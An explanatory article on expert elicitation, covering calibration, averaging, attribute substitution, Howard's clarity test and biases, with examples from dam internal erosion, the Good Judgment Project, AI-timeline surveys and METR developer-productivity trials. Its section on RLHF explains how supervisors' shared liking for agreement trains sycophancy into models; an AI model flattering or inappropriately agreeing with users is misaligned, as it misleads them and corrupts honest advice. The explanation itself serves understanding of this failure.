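# How to elicit reliable information and values from a human expert

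## What expert elicitation is and how an answer can mislead

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining a person's judgement about something uncertain, in a form that other people can use and check. Engineers, volcanologists and regulators use it when they must decide before measurements are available. The judgement is usually a number, with an estimate of how far off it might be. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating the procedure as a cheap alternative to scientific research.

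British dams are a typical case. Many older embankment dams in the UK hold back water with a core of compacted wet clay, known as puddle clay. Water leaking through the dam can carry soil away and widen the leak, which engineers call internal erosion. To decide how often to inspect such a dam, one needs to know how long it would last after a leak was discovered if nobody intervened. Records are little help because owners lower the reservoir when they find a serious leak.

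*Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process* (Brown and Aspinall, 2004) describes a government research project that asked experts about internal erosion in dams. Eleven experts attended the second and final workshop: seven from engineering consultancies, two academics and two representatives of dam owners. For each quantity, they gave a best estimate, a low value that the truth had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 5% chance of exceeding. They answered separately, and the organisers reported the results back to the group without names. The combined best estimate of the time to failure ran from less than a day for the fastest-failing 2% of dams to about four months for the slowest 2%.

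The project team was the elicitor, meaning whoever asks the questions and uses the answers. The target quantity is the fact, probability or value that the elicitor wants to learn. Here it was the time from when a leak looked bad enough to call in an inspecting engineer to when the flow grew so large that nobody could control the reservoir any longer.

"Expert" is harder to define. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) describes two extremes: an expert can be anybody who will give you a prediction, or only somebody whose probability you would adopt as your own without changing it. DeGroot concedes that the second definition has a problem when you consult two advisers, because after hearing one you would no longer simply adopt the other's probability. For most practical purposes, an expert is someone who knows the field better than the elicitor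 does, which does not establish how good that person's estimates are.

Some questions do not suit expert elicitation. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) gives two examples. The speed of light needs no expert judgement because anyone can look up the measurement, and the behaviour of a god has no relevant science. Colson and Cooke's ideal target is a quantity that can be measured in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. The survival time of an unattended leaking dam also fits that description. Drawing on *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014), they add that there may be no predictive expertise to elicit when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

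### Accuracy, calibration and informativeness

People often call an expert "reliable" without saying which of several qualities they mean. Accuracy is how close the expert's answers are to the truth. Calibration is how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so a well-calibrated expert's 90% claims come true about 90% of the time. Informativeness is how narrow or decisive their stated uncertainty is, whether or not it is accurate. In an example from Colson and Cooke, a range of 0.05 to 0.10 for the share of a population exposed to some hazard is far more informative than a range of 0.03 to 0.90, though the narrower range may be wrong.

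Weather forecasts show how an expert can have one of these qualities and lack another. Suppose that rain falls on 50 of the next 100 days. A cautious forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every morning. A bold forecaster announces 100% on 50 mornings and 0% on the other 50, and is right on 40 days in each group. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but tells the public nothing about which days will be wet. The bold forecaster gives the public useful information about which days will be wet, but is poorly calibrated because he claims certainty every day and is wrong on 20 of the 100.

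Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, analyse such cases with three scores, and lower is better for each. A day with rain counts as 1 and a day without rain as 0. The Brier score *B* measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. It is exactly the sum of the other two scores, *B* = *K* + *R*, for which days with the same forecast are grouped together. The calibration score *K* is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its days on which rain fell. The refinement score *R* is the variance of the weather within the groups, and it is low when the forecaster has separated wet days from dry ones.

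| Forecaster | *K* | *R* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bold: 100% or 0%, right four days in five | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Bold, with the forecasts relabelled 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Coin-tosser: 100% or 0% at random, right half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The overconfident forecaster is more accurate than the calibrated but cautious one. The overconfident forecasts contain knowledge about the weather, and relabelling them with better probabilities keeps that knowledge while removing the false certainty. Foster and Hart prove that this can be done without waiting for the end of the record. If each forecast is replaced with the share of rainy days among the earlier days that had the same forecast, the Brier score falls in the long run by at least the calibration score. Relabelling can't help the cautious forecaster, whose forecasts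 don't separate the days more likely to be rainy from the rest. Informativeness deserves no credit on its own, because the coin-tosser's forecasts are as decisive as the overconfident forecaster's but contain no knowledge about the weather.

Calibration alone also deserves little credit. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. DeGroot describes a "useless" forecaster who repeats your own probability back to you and is well calibrated by his definition.

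Relabelling requires many similar questions with known outcomes. A dam project has no such questions for its target quantity, so elicitors use test questions instead. These come from the expert's field, and the elicitor knows the answers or will soon know them. The UK project included 11 test questions alongside its 63 questions of interest.

### Four sources of a misleading answer

An expert's answer can be wrong because the expert's belief is wrong or because the answer doesn't match the belief. Colson and Cooke, following Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues, point out that nobody can directly measure the gap between belief and answer, since asking is the only way to find out what the expert believes. A sincere expert can give a bad number because of a slip, a gap in knowledge or a bias in judgement, and an expert seeking approval can give one even if they know better.

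Averaging several experts' answers reduces the error caused by slips. Suppose a dam would last 40 days, and nine engineers each estimate the time with independent errors of typically 12 days, because one misreads a flow rate and another multiplies carelessly. The average of their answers will typically be off by only 4 days. In general, if every answer contains a shared error *b* and an independent error with variance σ², the expected squared error of an average of *n* answers is *b*² + σ²/*n*. Adding people shrinks the σ²/*n* term but leaves *b*² unchanged. Averaging also can't fill a gap in knowledge. If none of the nine engineers has studied a dam with shoulders of glacial till, they need a measurement or a tenth engineer who has studied one.

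A single extreme answer can also distort an average. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, lists six experts' best estimates of the deaths behind a health claim that Kuwait made after the First Gulf War: 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. Their mean is 541, more than three times the highest of the other five estimates. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights gave 82, and weighting the experts by their scores on test questions gave 35. The United Nations commission that heard the claim rejected this form of evidence on the grounds that it was not actual data.

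Bias in judgement is the *b* in the formula. If all nine engineers learned from the same textbook and it makes them 20 days too pessimistic, their average will be about 20 days too low, and so will the average of ninety such engineers. The dam project may have had this problem. Its organisers also sent a questionnaire to 117 owners, engineers and research bodies, 19 of whom reported 34 serious incidents. The respondents judged that three-quarters of the dams would have lasted more than four months without intervention, but the workshop put that share at only about 2%. Brown and Aspinall call the elicitation broadly consistent with the questionnaire, which seems generous for this quantity. The two groups may have had different dams in mind, since an incident is more likely to end as a near miss if the erosion is slow enough for somebody to intervene. But if the workshop was biased, eleven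 more engineers with the same background would have shared the bias.

Another bias is overprecision, the habit of giving ranges too narrow for what one knows. The eleven experts at the same workshop showed it clearly when they estimated the failure time that only the slowest tenth of leaks would exceed. Each gave a 90% confidence range, so if they were well calibrated, about one range should miss the true value. But no value fell inside more than four of the ranges, so at least seven missed, whatever the true value is. Bad luck or an unclear question could explain one such result, but Brown and Aspinall judge that most of the dam experts gave ranges that were too narrow, as technical experts of all kinds tend to do. Pooling helps with this bias when the narrow ranges are scattered, because they combine into a wide one. It doesn't help engineers whose narrow ranges all cluster in the same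 place, and they need feedback on their past ranges.

Approval-seeking means giving the answer one expects the elicitor, or an audience, to like. Imagine an engineer who privately thinks a dam would fail in two days but says two weeks because a senior colleague has just told the room "about a month". More training in probability would not have improved that answer, because the engineer's belief was not the problem. Collecting answers separately and anonymously would have improved it, which is why the dam project did so. Anonymity within the group helps less if the expert also wants to please whoever reads the completed forms. *Using experts 'inexpertly' leads to policy failure, warn researchers* (2015) reports the view of risk researchers William Sutherland and Mark Burgman that personal values, mood and the prospect of gain or loss also sway expert advice.

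In flattery-seeking, by contrast, the person favours people, answers or systems that praise or agree with them. Suppose the elicitor asks a dam engineer which of two competing models of erosion is sounder, and the engineer prefers the one presented with a tribute to the engineer's own early papers. Anonymity won't help, because the engineer isn't trying to please anybody, and rewarding candour may also fail, because the preference can be sincere. The elicitor can instead remove the tribute, or show the same model to some engineers with it and to others without it, and compare the ratings.

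That comparison is one form of a more general check. An answer tracks the target quantity if it changes when the quantity changes and stays the same when only irrelevant features change, such as who is listening or who gets the praise. Checking this requires varying those features, because errors alone seldom show what caused them. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of an American broadcaster's forecasts with the weather at 42 places and found that the forecasts were biased towards rain, significantly so from April to September. A mistaken model of summer storms could cause such a bias. It could equally come from a forecaster's sense that viewers forgive an unneeded umbrella more readily than a soaking, in which case a better model would not remove it.

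### How the methods developed

*We're only in it for the knowledge?* counts the Delphi method among the first formal techniques of expert elicitation. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed it early in the Cold War at RAND, an American research organisation, to forecast how technology would affect warfare. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds.

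The next large step came in 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a reactor accident study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. Colson and Cooke describe it as the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement, because it documented the elicitation and opened it to scientific review. Brown and Aspinall trace the technique to the Challenger shuttle disaster of 1986, but the reactor study is eleven years older. Publishing the experts' numbers revealed how widely they differed, and regulators had to ask whose numbers to trust.

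In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts on test questions and giving more weight to those who score well. Cooke developed this into what he called the Classical Model, because it resembles hypothesis testing in classical statistics. Its longest trial took place on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), it was a key aid to decisions during the volcanic eruption of 1995 to 2018. A typical question was how likely lava was to start flowing again within a year, and on one occasion the pooled answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. Aspinall checked 110 of the forecasts against events using the Brier skill score, 1 − *B*/*B*₀, in which *B*₀ is the Brier score of somebody who always forecasts the long-run frequency. By this measure, 84 of the forecasts showed skill. Some of the failures concerned threats to life, and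 Aspinall attributes those to caution. Such caution may be wise in a decision, but an expert who builds it into a probability mixes a judgement about what matters with a judgement about what will happen.

Other groups relied more on discussion among experts than Cooke did. In the 1990s, O'Hagan had used a consensus approach to estimate a water company's investment needs and the permeability of rock at a possible nuclear waste site. He and Jeremy Oakley later produced the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, in which experts judge alone and then agree on one distribution with a facilitator's help. The IDEA protocol, which Burgman and colleagues developed in Australia, is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts discuss their first estimates and revise them privately, and the revised estimates are then combined mathematically.

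These methods were developed for questions of fact, such as how many days pass before a dam fails or whether a volcano erupts within the year. Such questions have a right answer even if nobody ever learns it. Colson and Cooke mention in passing that experts can also supply preferences, but don't pursue the point. A preference can't be scored against a measured value, and people sometimes form their preferences only while answering.

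### Supervisors of AI systems

Developers of AI systems nevertheless collect preferences in great numbers. A supervisor here is a person whose ratings, choices or instructions determine what developers train an AI system to do. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model produces two answers to the same request and a supervisor picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns every answer a score *r*. A standard formula sets the probability that a supervisor prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers with high scores. Anything that consistently influences the supervisors' choices also affects the scores.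 If supervisors pick answers that agree with them slightly more often than the answers deserve, such answers get higher scores, and training makes the model agree more. The result is sycophancy, an AI system's inappropriate agreement with, or praise of, its user. Pooling the choices of thousands of supervisors evens out their individual errors but does not remove a preference for agreement that they share.

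## Checking that an answer is about the quantity you want

An answer tracks the target quantity if it is sensitive to that quantity and invariant to everything else, including the wording of the question and the form of the reply. We can write the answer as *a*(*q*, *z*), where *q* is the target quantity and *z* is everything else. Sensitivity requires *a*(*q*₁, *z*) and *a*(*q*₂, *z*) to differ whenever *q*₁ and *q*₂ do, in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. Invariance requires *a*(*q*, *z*₁) = *a*(*q*, *z*₂) for any *z*₁ and *z*₂.

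People's answers vary from day to day, so *a* has to mean the average answer over many askings. People also can't respond to a change they have no way of learning about. If a cavity opened last night in the core of a dam, engineers' estimates won't change until somebody finds it. When a survey does find it, the estimates should change, even though the dam is the same as it was that morning. In practice, sensitivity means responding to evidence about the quantity, and *z* covers whatever is not evidence.

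An expert's answers track a quantity when they rise and fall with it, which is different from being accurate, sincere or consistent. An engineer who says "40 days" about every dam will be exactly right about a dam that lasts 40 days, but the answers don't track how long dams last. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is always wrong but still tracks weight, and its owner can subtract the two kilos. Sincerity is a match between the answer and the belief. An engineer who doubles every honest estimate to be on the safe side is insincere, but the answers still track the danger. Consistency means repeating the same answer when asked again and not contradicting oneself, which the engineer who always says "40 days" does without tracking anything.

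### Sincere answers to a different question

Errors are hardest to notice when an expert answers consistently and sincerely about the wrong quantity. Suppose an elicitor asks two engineers how likely each of four dams is to fail within ten years. One considers the state of each dam's clay core, while the other unknowingly considers how bad a failure would be, which depends on what lies downstream.

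| Engineer | Sound core, above farmland | Worn core, above farmland | Sound core, above a town | Worn core, above a town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks about the core | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Thinks about the damage | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |

Both engineers are sincere, and both would give the same numbers again next month. If the elicitor asks only about a sound dam above farmland and a worn one above a town, the two engineers' answers are identical. Past records wouldn't distinguish the engineers either if all the older dams in the region stand above towns. The elicitor can tell them apart only by asking about the dams in the two middle columns, where the condition of the core and the size of the town would lead to different numbers.

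The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named this kind of mistake attribute substitution. A person asked to judge an attribute that is hard to assess instead judges a related one that comes to mind more easily, and expresses the result on the scale the question called for. The probability that a clay core will give way is hard to assess, but a flooded town is easy to imagine, so the person reports a strong feeling of dread as a high percentage. Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind is another case. Principus (2022), in notes on Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, uses the book's term "bait and switch" and describes the swap as usually unconscious.

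Experts don't notice when they swap one quantity for another, so asking them whether they answered the right question does little good. Anonymity and rewards for candour help no more than they do against sincere flattery-seeking. Asking for reasons helps somewhat. If an engineer gives a dam a 5% chance of failure and all the reasons concern the school and the hospital below it, the elicitor has learned that the 5% reflects how bad a failure would be rather than how likely it is.

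### Howard's clarity test

An expert may also answer a different question from the one the elicitor meant because the wording is ambiguous. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, proposed the clarity test to detect this. He imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future, including every instrument reading, but has no judgement about what people mean. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking for an explanation.

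The question "Will the dam leak badly soon?" is too vague to identify a quantity. The table shows how to make it precise one step at a time, by specifying the time, the place, the unit and then the method of measurement.

| Wording | What the clairvoyant would still have to ask |
|---|---|
| Will the dam leak badly soon? | When is "soon"? |
| Will the dam leak badly during 2027? | Does water from a faulty outlet pipe count, or only water coming through the embankment? |
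| Will water leak badly through the embankment during 2027? | How much is "badly"? |
| Will more than 5 litres per second leak through the embankment at any time during 2027? | Who measures it, and where? Does a one-minute surge count? Does rainwater in the drain count? |
| Will the gauge in the drain at the foot of the embankment record an average above 5 litres per second over any 24 hours during 2027, leaving out days with rain and the two days after them? | What if the gauge breaks, or the owner empties the reservoir in March? |

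One more sentence resolves the remaining doubts by voiding the question if the gauge is out of order for more than thirty days or if the owner lowers the water by more than a metre. The expert then gives a probability, and in January 2028 anybody can look up whether the event happened.

The test is good at finding ambiguity, but it doesn't show whether the question is relevant. The final wording is about a gauge, while the owner cares about the dam. Five litres per second of clear water may be harmless, but a slower leak that runs brown is carrying the core away. Experts may also skim a long question and answer the short version in the top row of the table. It helps to ask them to restate the question in their own words before they give a number.

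Elicitors can also misread the answers to a clear question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. Some questions about the future of AI can't be settled by an objective measure, so an elicitor may ask panellists to predict what the panel will later judge. Suppose a panellist expects a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" in 2030. An elicitor who reads this as a 25% chance of rapid progress would be mistaken, because the panellist may be nearly certain that progress will be moderate and simply expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error over a question framed in this way, after which the institute revised its report.

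### Changing the quantity

The direct way to check sensitivity is to change the quantity and see whether the answers change. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues were unusually well placed to do this in the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of more than 500 world events in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question was about whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall. Kahneman predicted that forecasters would weigh the arguments for and against its fall but ignore how long a period the question covered, much as people say they would pay similar amounts to save 2,000 migratory birds or 200,000.

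Mellers tested the prediction by asking some forecasters how likely Assad was to fall within three months and others how likely he was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%. The superforecasters, the small group with the best records in the tournament, gave 15% and 24%.

A regime that falls within three months has also fallen within six, so the longer period must have at least as high a probability. Both groups' forecasts met that minimum. But the ordinary forecasters gave Assad a 60% chance of surviving the first three months and added only one percentage point of risk for the next three. This implies that a regime that survived the first three months would have had a 1/60 chance, or under 2%, of falling in the next three. It is hard to think of a reason why the risk would drop from 40% to 2% at that point. The superforecasters' numbers imply a smaller drop, from 15%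 in the first three months to 9/85, or about 11%, in the next three. Their six-month forecast of 24% was close to the 28% that a steady risk of 15% every three months would have given.

The comparison doesn't show which answer is wrong. A figure of 40% might be sensible for six months and far too high for three, or too high for both. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, which favours the lower numbers, but one outcome can't settle whether a forecast was reasonable. The comparison also required separate groups. Somebody who sees both versions will notice the difference and adjust the second answer to suit it, and would then look sensitive to the time frame without having thought any harder about Syria. For the same reason, passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. A person can raise an answer just because the number of months printed in the question went up.

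Often the elicitor doesn't know how far an answer should move. For time periods, and in other cases where one event contains another, the elicitor can work out the direction by logic. For the dams, the elicitor would already have to know that a worn core is more dangerous than a sound one, and by how much.

### Rewording the question

To check invariance, the elicitor keeps the quantity fixed and changes something that should make no difference, most simply the wording. The best-known failure of invariance comes from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, surveyed in October 2023. The team gave random subsets of respondents different versions of many questions to find out how much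 the wording mattered.

In one version, 1,714 respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, 774 were asked about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

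An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the forecast date for occupations is later in every edition of the survey. The table shows the year by which the pooled forecast gave each event a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
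|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (a response rate of 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The gap has shrunk in the last two editions, but it is still nearly three times the 19 years by which the forecast for tasks has moved since 2016, which is the change newspapers report.

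Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, and Portfolio reports the same about the newest edition. The 2023 paper suggests some possible explanations, though none would be a good reason for a difference of 56 years. Respondents may not think of tasks and occupations as closely connected. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And the question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Having just thought of such an occupation, respondents may well give a later date, which would be a question-order effect (discussed in the next section).

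The form of the reply mattered as well. Half of the respondents named the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other half received fixed numbers of years and gave probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw 2023 answers, before anybody had fitted curves to them. These are the medians:

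| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name the year when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task chose one 20 years away. Respondents asked for the probability within 20 years said 30%, and they gave 50% only for 40 years. The form of the question therefore doubled the time until a 50% chance. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect. Among respondents asked for a probability, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation.

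Adamczewski recommends, with only moderate confidence, merging the answers to the survey's two questions into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He argues that publishing them separately left room for selective reading, and he finds that the earlier dates for tasks have circulated far more widely. The merged range is a fairer headline than 2047 alone, but merging can't repair a failure of invariance. If one wording led people to think about something other than the target quantity, half of the merged forecast is about that other thing, and nobody knows which half.

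The clarity test shows part of the problem. A clairvoyant would ask which tasks count as "every task" and how finely to divide them, and the survey leaves respondents to decide. The definitions also describe a world so far from the present that people probably imagine something easier instead. They may think of recent AI progress when they read "task" and of a whole working life when they read "occupation". This is a guess, but it would explain a large and stable gap between two groups of sincere experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, lists framing effects among the well-documented biases of such surveys, along with the risk that researchers who are optimistic about the field are over-represented.

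Some rewordings change the answers less. The same surveys used several wordings of a question about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. In 2024, by Portfolio's account, the average was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for three versions pooled. These answers varied much less than the dates did, but that is reassuring only if the versions mean the same thing. If one version covered the next hundred years and another covered all of the future, equal answers would be a failure, as in the Assad example. Before rewording a question, the elicitor has to decide whether the new wording changes the quantity, because that determines whether a given pair of answers passes or fails the check.

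Rewording the question also can't expose a substitution if the expert answers about the same wrong quantity each time. The engineer who thinks about damage will do so whether the question uses the word "failure", "collapse" or "breach".

### Adding up and recomputing

An elicitor can check whether probabilities are consistent without knowing the true values. The simplest check is to also ask for the probability that the event won't happen, since the two should add up to 100%. Suppose some engineers put the chance that a dam fails within ten years at 25%, and similar engineers put the chance that it survives the ten years at 90%. The total is 115%, so at least one group's answers depend on which outcome the question named. Asking one engineer both questions in a row is nearly useless, because the engineer can subtract the first answer from 100 to get the second.

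Experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in the 1990s suggest that this check is rather easy to pass. People's probabilities for the two sides of a yes-or-no question usually added up to about 100%. When the experimenters split one side into several named possibilities, the total tended to rise well above that. Elicitors therefore learn more by asking separately for the probabilities of failure from internal erosion, from a flood over the crest and from any other cause, and comparing their sum with the expert's probability of failure from any cause.

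An expert's probabilities can add up to 100% and still be about the wrong quantity. For example, an engineer who is asked about failure but thinks about damage might give 5% for failure and 95% for survival.

Splitting an estimate into steps is more likely to expose that engineer. For a dam to fail through an unattended leak, a serious leak has to start, the inspectors have to miss it, and the missed leak has to grow until it breaches the embankment. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a leak within ten years at 20%, the chance that inspectors miss it at 30%, and the chance that a missed leak breaches the dam at 10%. Multiplying these gives 0.6%, compared with a direct answer of 5%. The size of the town isn't obviously relevant to any of the three steps, so it is less likely to influence the engineer's estimates of them.

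The 0.6% figure could still be wrong. The steps leave out floods over the crest, which the direct answer may have included. Errors also multiply. If each of the three estimates is 50% too high, the product is more than three times the correct value. A discrepancy is useful because the interviewer can show it to the expert and ask which number they would change.

Grace and colleagues recomputed their forecast by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then projecting the remaining time at the same pace. If an area had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, it would need another fifteen. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations.

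The projection concerns one area of AI, while the direct question concerns every task, so comparing them doesn't clearly support the earlier date. AI can't do every task until the slowest area is finished, and if half of the projections run past 19 years, that area should take much longer. The closeness of 19 and 24 years may mean that researchers answered the question about every task by thinking of the tasks they work on. The projection also ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents reported that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Accounting for acceleration would make the projected date earlier.

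### Comparing self-reports with measurements

An elicitor who can measure the target quantity, at least sometimes, can compare the expert's answers with the measurement instead of inferring a problem from answers that conflict. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison with software developers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers forecast the tools' effect on their working time beforehand and estimated it again at the end.

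The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Measured times were 19% longer with AI than without it.

These experts were reporting on their own work shortly after doing it, with no obvious reason to lie, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. The experience of the study moved their average estimate only four points towards the truth, leaving it still far off. One possible explanation is that they substituted effort for time. Developers never observe how long a task would have taken without AI, but they can easily recall how effortful the work felt, and a tool can make work feel easier without making it shorter. The trial's abstract does not give a cause for the misjudgement. The trial examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown itself, such as the size and quality standards of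 the projects.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both estimates are in the opposite direction from the first trial's, but both intervals include no effect.

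METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI tools currently help. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers had withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because the experiment might have randomly assigned them to do those tasks without AI. Suppose AI halves the time on five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds the five tasks that benefit, the experiment records no saving. The progress report adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once on different tasks, so the time each task takes is a worse measure of how much a developer finishes in a day.

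The clock was accurate throughout, but the recorded times did not reliably reflect the quantity METR wanted, so a measurement needs the same scrutiny as an answer. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the experiment is only very weak evidence of how much more. METR bases the first claim on conversations with participants, although the first trial gave good reason to doubt such evidence, and METR repeats in the same update that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

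The second experiment produced a better test of whether developers can predict which tasks benefit from AI. The first trial had compared averages, and an average forecast can be far off even when the individual forecasts separate the tasks that benefit from those that don't. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the new data from outside METR, found that AI sped up work by 6% over the whole sample and by 12% on the tasks that developers had predicted, before the random draw, AI would shorten substantially. If that difference is real, the forecasts held some information about which tasks benefit more, and an elicitor could use them to rank tasks while ignoring the size of the predicted speedups. The withheld tasks limit this result too, since developers had probably removed many of those for which they predicted the largest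 speedups.

Most claims about time saved come without a measurement to check them against. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey. Among the adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff may have better tools, more suitable tasks or more practice. They may also have a rosier impression of a product their employer sells. Self-reports alone can't separate these explanations, and the METR trial is a reason not to assume that the last one is negligible.

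Replacing the self-report with a count from the company's records helps only if the count measures the quantity you want. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling. If AI systems write longer code to do the same job, the number of lines goes up without any increase in research.

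## Mistakes and biases in one person's judgement

On average, the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped up their work, but it had slowed them down. An error that tends in one direction, like this one, is a bias. With random error, the same person answers the same question differently on different days, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

Suppose a dam would last 40 days after a leak, and an engineer who assesses it four times over a year says 22, 31, 26 and 33 days. The average answer is 28 days, so the bias is 12 days on the low side, and the variance of the answers is 18.5. The average squared error is 162.5, which is the squared bias (144) plus the variance (18.5). The elicitor can measure the scatter by asking again, but needs the true value to measure the bias. An engineer who said 28 days all four times would look dependable despite being 12 days too low.

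Real estimates can scatter much more than that. In a 2007 study by Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen, seven experienced software professionals estimated the work needed for 60 programming tasks, six of which came up twice. A person's two estimates of the same task differed by 71% on average. Averaging one person's repeated answers, like averaging a group's, reduces only the scatter.

### Anchoring, availability and partition dependence

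Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to move toward a number they have just seen or thought of. In the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or at 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

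Elicitors can supply anchors by accident, for instance by mentioning in a briefing that another dam failed after ten days. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues warn that experts may anchor on background information, even on irrelevant numbers in it. They advise elicitors to hold this information back until the experts have given their first answers. The experts can then use it when they discuss and revise those answers.

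Tversky and Kahneman called the habit of judging frequency by ease of recall "availability", and tested it in 1973 with recorded lists of 39 names. One list contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and other lists reversed the sexes. Of 99 people who heard a list and judged whether it had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Similarly, an engineer who has seen a town flooded by a dam failure will remember it more easily than the hundreds of old dams that have never given trouble. Asking the engineer how many similar dams there are and how many have failed, before asking about a particular dam, may counteract this effect.

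Partition dependence means that answers shift with how the elicitor divides up the options. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to divide the cases in which a car fails to start among seven headings, including "all other problems", which received about 8%. A second group saw the list without the headings for the starter, the ignition and mischief, to which the first group had given a total of 39%. "All other problems" now covered those cases too, so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

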